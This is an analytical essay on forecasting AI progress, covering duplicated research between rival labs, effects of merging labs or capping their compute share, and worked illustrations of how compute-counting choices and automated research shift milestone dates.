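The best evidence on overlap comes from cases where one lab reproduced another's result. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several labs had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first such model, and that some used several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 ten times that, though the o1 figure is speculative. The author also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement.

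The time from announcement to imitation understates how far behind the imitators were, because OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it. Some methods are never recognizable in a product, and those may take much longer to spread.

A similar case from biology is better documented. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a system called RoseTTAFold that scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold may also have needed only half the training compute. The team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design, but not the exact architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold came out. The academics had learned enough to skip much of DeepMind's research, but they still had to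 work out many details that DeepMind already knew.

MiniMax and Z.ai are behind the frontier but still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy the leading labs' methods. Some of these experiments must repeat work that a leading lab has already done, while others adapt a known method to the lab's own models or look for something new. The spending figures don't separate them. The two companies together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, so even if all their research were duplication, excluding it would hardly change the industry total. The duplication that matters for forecasts is among the largest labs, which don't publish what they work on.

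Such overlap seems common, judging by past inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, and Gabrovski cites a legal study that found the same pattern in nearly every major invention. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note that counting repeated discoveries understates how much research effort is duplicated, though perhaps not by much. Presumably many teams give up once a rival succeeds, and others repeat a failure that nobody reported.

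The delay formula can convert this evidence into a rough position between the limits. If each lab learns everything its rivals discover after some lag, its algorithms are never further behind the pool's than that lag. If four labs duplicate all of each other's work and compute grows fourfold a year, each lab's algorithms are a year behind a pooled project's, which delays effective compute by 0.49 years. A six-month lag delays it by at most half as much, about 0.24 years, and a three-month lag by at most 0.12 years.

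This assumes that the labs' experiments don't overlap in the meantime. If 39% of them did, as in Gabrovski's calibration, the field would have only 61% of its nominal experiment compute, which would set it back another 0.17 years. The 39% figure describes the whole economy, where patents rather than secrecy and talent shape competition, so it is only a stand-in for AI labs. Together, the two effects of duplicated research set the field back by about three and a half to five months, compared with nearly six months if labs duplicated everything. Separate training runs set it back a further six months no matter how fast ideas spread.

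If labs took a year or more to pick up rivals' techniques, they would end up duplicating all of each other's work. The cases above suggest that labs have been faster than that when they could see a technique in a released product. For these techniques, counting only one lab's research compute understates what rivals contribute, while counting the industry total overstates it.

### Whether rivalry speeds up progress

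The comparison so far has held total compute fixed, which favors the merged project. But competition might make the labs try more ideas, check one another's results and spend more.

The argument from variety is that rival labs try different approaches. Epoch AI suggests that labs with little compute have more reason to try risky methods that might save a lot of it. A frontier lab may prefer proven methods, because its failed runs cost many times more than a small lab's. DeepSeek, for example, introduced a more efficient attention mechanism and a new reinforcement learning algorithm, both of which larger labs can read about and use. A single project pursuing one research direction might have found neither.

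Epoch AI doubts that this gives smaller labs an overall advantage. OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute than most labs, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Testing whether a method works at large scale also takes a lot of compute, so dividing the chips makes it harder for each lab to tell which of its methods work. Secrecy also reduces variety, because labs that can't see each other's projects may all choose the one that looks most promising. This is how projects go untouched in Gabrovski's model.

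Replication has some value too. A method that works in two labs with different data and software is more likely to be a real improvement, and one lab's failure to reproduce a result may save the others from building on an error. A second lab's success also shows everyone that a goal is achievable. Strictly, these experiments are not duplicated effort, because they add to what the labs collectively know. The three limiting cases exaggerate the loss because they treat any repeated experiment as worthless. But a lab only needs to confirm an important result once or twice, and if a rival replicates it in secret, other labs learn nothing from the replication.

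The most important argument is that labs afraid of losing customers to a rival may spend more than a single company would. To make up for their separation, by the delay formula, four labs that wholly duplicated one another's research would together need four times as much compute as a merged project to reach a given capability at the same time. If they shared every finding immediately and only trained separately, they would need twice as much as the merged project.

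Jones and Williams give reasons to think the effect on spending could be that large. A firm in a race counts its own chance of winning, but not the loss it causes a rival doing the same work. In their model, firms that took this duplication into account would cut the share of output they spend on R&D by a fraction 1 − λ. With λ at 0.5, they would spend half as much. A merged AI project that halved its compute for this reason would lose half a year at fourfold annual growth, about as much as four labs lose by training separately. With λ at 0.2, it would cut compute by 80% and lose 1.2 years, more than four labs could lose by duplicating everything. The calculation uses a model of the American economy, so it supports little more than the order of magnitude.

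Jones and Williams conclude that firms usually do too little research despite the duplication, because inventors capture only part of the benefit of their inventions. In a typical calibration with λ at 0.5, the best level of R&D is 1.7 times the actual level. With λ at 0.25, firms already spend about the right amount, so the conclusion depends on λ being higher than the average that Sequeira and Neves found.

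The investment argument is also weaker in the short run, because the industry can't quickly make more chips. When several labs bid for the same installed chips, much of the extra spending goes into higher prices. It adds compute only to the extent that it takes chips away from other uses or, a few years later, pays for new factories and data centers. Rivalry may well have helped raise the large sums that labs now spend, but a forecast of the next two years depends on how much the total would shrink if the labs merged. Much of the hardware is already in place or on order.

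### Forcing labs to pool their compute

Proposals to merge labs are a useful test of how much rivalry slows AI progress. In one of the two endings of AI 2027, the US government has the trailing American companies hand most of their compute to the leading one, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. The leader's compute grows 3.4-fold a year in Dean's forecast, so this 2.5-fold jump equals up to nine months of growth.

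Part of that gain depends on how much the leader had already learned from the others. If their discoveries had reached it immediately, pooling would help only by allowing a larger training run, for a gain of a little under five months. If none of their discoveries had reached it, the leader would eventually gain the full nine months. It could begin a larger run as soon as its engineers had connected the chips, but the additional experiments would take a year or more to have most of their effect on A.

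A merger also changes the labs' incentives, which the calculation leaves out. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that each choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but faster development raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of every lab. Since each lab counts only its own part of that loss, all of them go faster than they would if they chose jointly.

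In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. With two competing labs, each uses 11% of its compute for capability research. That share rises to 50% with three labs and to 95%, the model's maximum, with four.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the competition so that three labs spend 50%. The results are therefore not estimates of how fast real labs would go. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule still slows development, but the labs' incentives to race and to coordinate are much closer together.

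The model also doesn't measure duplication. Each lab keeps its own compute when another enters, so a new lab doesn't divide a fixed stock of chips. When all labs publish their findings, Gan assumes that the shared frontier advances according to their *average* research share. Several labs that publish everything therefore progress no faster than one lab with the same share, and the model leaves out what they would gain by learning different things from one another. Publication slows the labs in the model because no lab can get ahead by speeding up and each bears the full risk that its research adds.

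A rough combination of the two approaches still shows that a cut in research share could outweigh the gain in compute. If three equal labs became two, each would have 1.5 times as much compute, worth 0.29 years at fourfold annual growth. If each also cut its research share from 50% to 11%, as in Gan's model, it would lose almost 1.1 years. The extra compute speeds up the leader only if the merged lab keeps using it for research. A forecaster who adds the trailing labs' chips to the leader's total after a merger assumes that it does.

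## The same inputs under each count: how far the date moves

The choice of count changes a forecast only if the counts start to grow at different rates. This holds whether labs merge, run short of chips or reallocate the ones they have. The worked examples below show the size of the effect using round numbers, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

### When every share stays the same

The invented industry from the first section has 10 million H100e worldwide, 500,000 of them doing R&D at one lab, and a final run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. We assume that a milestone needs a run 1,000 times larger, and that the world stock quadruples every year while all shares stay constant.

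| Count | Now | Needed for the milestone | Years at fourfold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World compute stock | 10 million H100e | 10 billion H100e | 5.0 |
| One lab's R&D compute | 500,000 H100e | 500 million H100e | 5.0 |
| Largest training run | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP | 5.0 |

Each row needs a thousandfold increase, which takes ln 1,000 / ln 4 = 5.0 years.

Algorithmic progress doesn't make the forecast dates differ as long as every forecaster fits it to the same past. If λ/β is 0.95 and experiment compute quadruples every year, A grows 3.7-fold a year. A forecaster who counts only the largest run extrapolates that trend, and one who counts research compute derives the same rate from the growth in experiment compute, so they agree on when effective compute will reach any given level.

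The shares have not been constant. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's compute quadrupled, and that the compute of the largest runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. These differences affect any forecast that converts compute growth into capability growth with a fixed ratio, as Whitfill and colleagues do for R&D compute. Suppose the time horizon has grown 3.3-fold a year, its pace before 2025, and all three kinds of compute then slow to 2.25-fold growth. A forecaster who fitted the ratio to fivefold growth in the largest run would expect the horizon to double every 14 months. Fitting it to the lab's fourfold growth gives 12 months, and fitting it to the world's threefold growth gives 9.5. The last forecast is probably too optimistic, because some of the past progress came from the labs' rising share of the world's chips rather than growth in the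 total.

### Slower growth in compute

Now suppose a milestone requires a million times more effective compute, and the growth of all compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year. The shares stay constant, so every forecaster sees the same slowdown in chips. The time to the milestone is

years = ln(10^6) / (g_C + g_A)

where g_C and g_A are the logarithmic growth rates of training compute and algorithms.

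| Case | g_C | g_A | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pace, either count | 1.39 | 1.32 | 5.1 |
| Slowdown, largest-run count with A on its old trend | 0.69 | 1.32 | 6.9 |
| Slowdown, research count with A following experiments | 0.69 | 0.66 | 10.2 |

The two slowdown forecasts assume the same number of chips but are more than three years apart, entirely because of A. After 6.9 years, when one forecaster expects the milestone, the other expects the lab to have only about 1/90 of the effective compute it needs. A forecaster who starts from the industry total could get either date, because a projection of chips doesn't include a rule for algorithmic progress and they have to add one.

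The 10.2-year figure is based on the assumption that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute does. According to the ideas production function, it would slow gradually, because A starts low enough that new ideas are relatively easy to find. The milestone then takes 9.5 years with a λ of 0.65 and 8.8 years with a λ of 0.3.

Counting research staff as an input also makes the slowdown milder. Suppose researchers have two-thirds of the weight in research and their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as in the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues. With λ/β raised so that A still grew 3.7-fold a year before the slowdown, the milestone takes 8.5 years to reach, about halfway between the two results in the table.

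The 6.9 years may also be too short, because algorithmic progress may depend on the size of the training run itself, even if the amount of research stays the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations that save more compute in larger runs: the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Together they make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, though that figure rests on extrapolation. If 88% of the growth in A followed the size of the run and the rest stayed on its old trend, the milestone would take 9.7 years. A forecaster who counted only the largest run would then get nearly the same date as one who counted research compute.

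If the slowdown starts two years from now, the forecasts are 6.2 and 8.2 years, so the gap shrinks from more than three years to two. The choice of count makes no difference for a milestone that the lab reaches before the slowdown.

### A ceiling on the labs' share

The industry total is most useful when labs are growing faster than the supply of chips. Suppose two labs together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, but can't get more than 50% of the total. How long would it take them to increase their compute 1,000-fold?

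Without the ceiling, it takes 5.0 years, as before. With it, the labs end up with 50% of a larger stock, so the world stock has to grow by a factor of 1,000 × 20% / 50%, or 400:

years = ln 400 / ln(annual growth of the world stock)

This takes 5.5 years if the world stock triples every year and 7.4 years if it grows 2.25-fold annually. Both rates are plausible. Epoch AI expects computing capacity to grow two- to threefold a year if AI spending grows 70% a year, roughly the recent pace at the largest cloud companies.

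The date depends more on how fast the world's compute stock grows than on the exact ceiling on the labs' share. Raising that ceiling from 50% to 80% brings the date forward by only about five months if the world stock triples every year, and seven months if it grows 2.25-fold. Starting closer to the ceiling delays it by about as much. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had close to 30% of the world's compute by late 2026. Starting from that share, with a 50% ceiling, the thousandfold increase takes 5.8 years at the faster growth rate and 7.9 at the slower one.

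A forecaster who extrapolates either the largest run or a lab's R&D compute will miss the ceiling altogether. But once they include it, they still have to decide how algorithms respond. For the million-fold increase in effective compute from the previous example, the times are:

| Growth of the world stock | A stays on its old trend | A follows experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ceiling on the labs' share | 5.1 years | 5.1 years |
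| 3-fold a year, 50% ceiling | 5.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 2.25-fold a year, 50% ceiling | 6.1 years | 7.6 years |

In the last row, the labs reach the ceiling after 1.6 years. Until then, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. Afterwards it grows 8.4-fold a year if algorithms stay on their old trend, or 4.9-fold if they depend on experiments. If the world stock triples every year, the labs take 3.2 years to reach the ceiling. Less of the required growth then remains, so the choice of count matters little.

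### Moving research compute into the final run

A lab can also enlarge its final run without getting any more chips. Suppose it raises the share of R&D compute in final runs from 10% to 40%, while its total compute keeps growing fourfold a year. Its final runs become four times larger than they would have been. At the original pace, effective compute grows at a logarithmic rate of 2.70 a year, so someone who counts only the largest run brings the date forward by

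ln 4 / 2.70 = 0.51 years

But experiments fall from 90% to 60% of the lab's R&D compute. In the long run, that makes A about a third lower than it would otherwise have been. Someone who counts research compute therefore gets a smaller gain:

[ln 4 + 0.95 × ln(60/90)] / 2.70 = 0.37 years

The difference is less than two months. The gain is a full half-year at first, then shrinks as running fewer experiments slows algorithmic progress. Counting only the world's chips shows no change.

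The two forecasts diverge more if the lab shifts even more of its R&D compute to final runs. At a 90% share, the largest-run forecast moves 0.8 years earlier, while the research forecast hardly changes. In the long run, the best share for final runs is 1/(1 + λ/β), or 51%. None of these changes has a lasting effect on growth, because the share cannot exceed 100%.

The calculation probably overstates the benefit of moving compute into final runs. OpenAI's actual share of about 10% would be optimal only if λ/β were 9, far above any estimate for AI. The formula may leave out good reasons for labs to keep final runs small. For example, a larger model costs more to serve, and some of the compute outside the final run produces its training data.

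### The shifts in published models

Published models usually differ in many ways at once, so comparing their dates reveals little about the effect of the choice of count. A few forecasters have estimated the effect of one change at a time. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, reran the Full Takeoff Model with a lower training requirement and compared its assumptions with those of Biological Anchors. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, kept Cotra's model but replaced her projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms with superforecasters' projections from a 2022 forecasting tournament that also included experts. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record at predicting events.

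The table sets such estimates beside the illustrations. The milestones and starting dates differ, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

| Change | Source | Shift in the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms stay on trend | Illustration | 1.8 years later |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms slow with it | Illustration | 5.1 years later |
| Labs' share stops at 50%, world stock triples yearly | Illustration | 0.5 years later |
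| Labs' share stops at 50%, world stock grows 2.25-fold | Illustration | 2.4 years later |
| Final runs rise from 10% to 40% of R&D compute | Illustration | 0.4 to 0.5 years earlier |
| Experiment compute becomes a separate input | Kokotajlo and colleagues | About 1 year later |
| Compute and workforce grow more slowly | Kokotajlo and colleagues | About 1 year later |
| Spending on the largest run grows faster | Davidson | About 2 years earlier |
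| AI speeds up progress before full automation | Davidson | About 6 years earlier |
| OpenAI's compute growth slows, one-month horizon at 50% reliability | Whitfill and colleagues | 4 years later |
| The same slowdown, one-month horizon at 80% reliability | Whitfill and colleagues | 7 years later |
| Each doubling of the horizon stops getting easier | Kokotajlo and colleagues | 5 years later |
| Median training requirement falls from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP | Davidson | 9.6 years earlier |
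| Superforecasters' inputs replace Cotra's | Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar | About 40 years later |

In the comparisons that come closest to changing only how compute is counted, the forecast date moves by about a year or less. Larger shifts appear when growth in compute slows for a long time and the forecaster assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute.

A one-year shift is also within the range of forecasters' ordinary revisions. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that new evidence in the first quarter of 2026 had moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half. A few months before, Lifland had moved his own median about as far in the other direction, from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages.

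### The compute requirement and its growth

The amount of compute that transformative AI requires is a larger source of uncertainty. At the original pace in the illustrations, each tenfold increase in the requirement delays the milestone by ln 10 / 2.70, or 0.85 years. After the slowdown, with algorithmic progress following experiment compute, the delay is 1.7 years. Cotra's median requirements for short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude, which moves the date by 6 years at the faster pace and 12 at the slower one.

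In the older models, compute grows more slowly, so the requirement matters even more. By Davidson's figures, raising it from roughly 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP moves the date from 2043 to 2062 in Biological Anchors and from 2038 to 2050 in the Full Takeoff Model. The shift is smaller in the second model partly because AI there speeds up research before it can do everything. Davidson also assumes a wider gap between partial and full automation when the requirement is higher, which gives AI more time to help.

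The requirement also comes first in his ranking of the seven parameters that most affect the speed of takeoff, and the share of the world's compute in the largest run is not on the list. However, the ranking does not cover effects on the date of full automation.

The superforecasters' inputs shift the date by about 40 years without a change of count, which shows how much the growth rate matters. Their median forecasts implied that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years and that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years. At those rates, the largest affordable run grows only 1.29-fold a year, compared with 1.87-fold in Cotra's early projection. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but not by enough to offset the slower growth in compute.

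The superforecasters' inputs were poor. They expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar could already tell in July 2023 that this was too low. The date of about 2090 also differs from the superforecasters' own view. They gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, under a definition that required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The model is also so sensitive to the training requirement that a low enough value would give an early date even with the superforecasters' inputs.

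For the more recent models, the main uncertainties are how fast ideas get harder to find (β) and how quickly research becomes automated as AI improves. In Kwa's eight-parameter model at METR, even a β of 0.9, near the top of his range, gives a median of 2034. Slower automation alone would push the median into 2036 only if raising the automated share of research tasks from 50% to 73% took more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Kwa thinks the date would fall after 2036 only if automation were slow and β were also high.

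The AI Futures Model is more sensitive, since Kwa could change one time-horizon parameter and move its date for the Automated Coder by 21 years.

### Whether research escapes the compute limit

All the illustrations assume that progress depends on a growing supply of compute. If AI can do the research, algorithms might improve faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. The later part of the forecast would then depend much less on how quickly labs acquire new chips.

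Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also works out when this would happen with a fixed human workforce. In the model, better AI helps research in two ways. It can do a larger share of the tasks (capability), and it can do more work per chip on the tasks it already does (efficiency). With improvements in efficiency alone, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

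Tadepalli expresses the two requirements as returns on research:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / [(1 − σ)β]

When A rises by 1%, the work AI does per chip rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both returns are above 1. Below that, each round of improvements adds too little research to produce the next, harder round.

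Tadepalli estimates from data on recent progress that the capability return is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency return is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and all the other inputs together account for 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress accelerate indefinitely, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

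An efficiency return of 1.07 would accelerate algorithmic progress only slowly at first. In the model's long run, ten doublings of cumulative research would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast. A return well above 1 would change the dates much more.

In this model, "compute" means only the chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli doesn't account for the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments or training holds back progress, so the 49% is not an overall probability. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether experiments impose such a limit, and their two estimates support opposite conclusions.

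Automated research could move the date more than the choice of count does. In the slowdown example, a lab whose algorithms depend on experiments needs 5.1 years for each of two thousandfold increases in effective compute, so it reaches the milestone after 10.2 years. If automated research took over after the first increase and completed the second in one year, the lab would reach the milestone after 6.1 years. With algorithms on their old trend, the same assumption would bring the milestone forward from 6.9 years to 4.4. The difference between the two counts would therefore shrink from more than three years to less than two.
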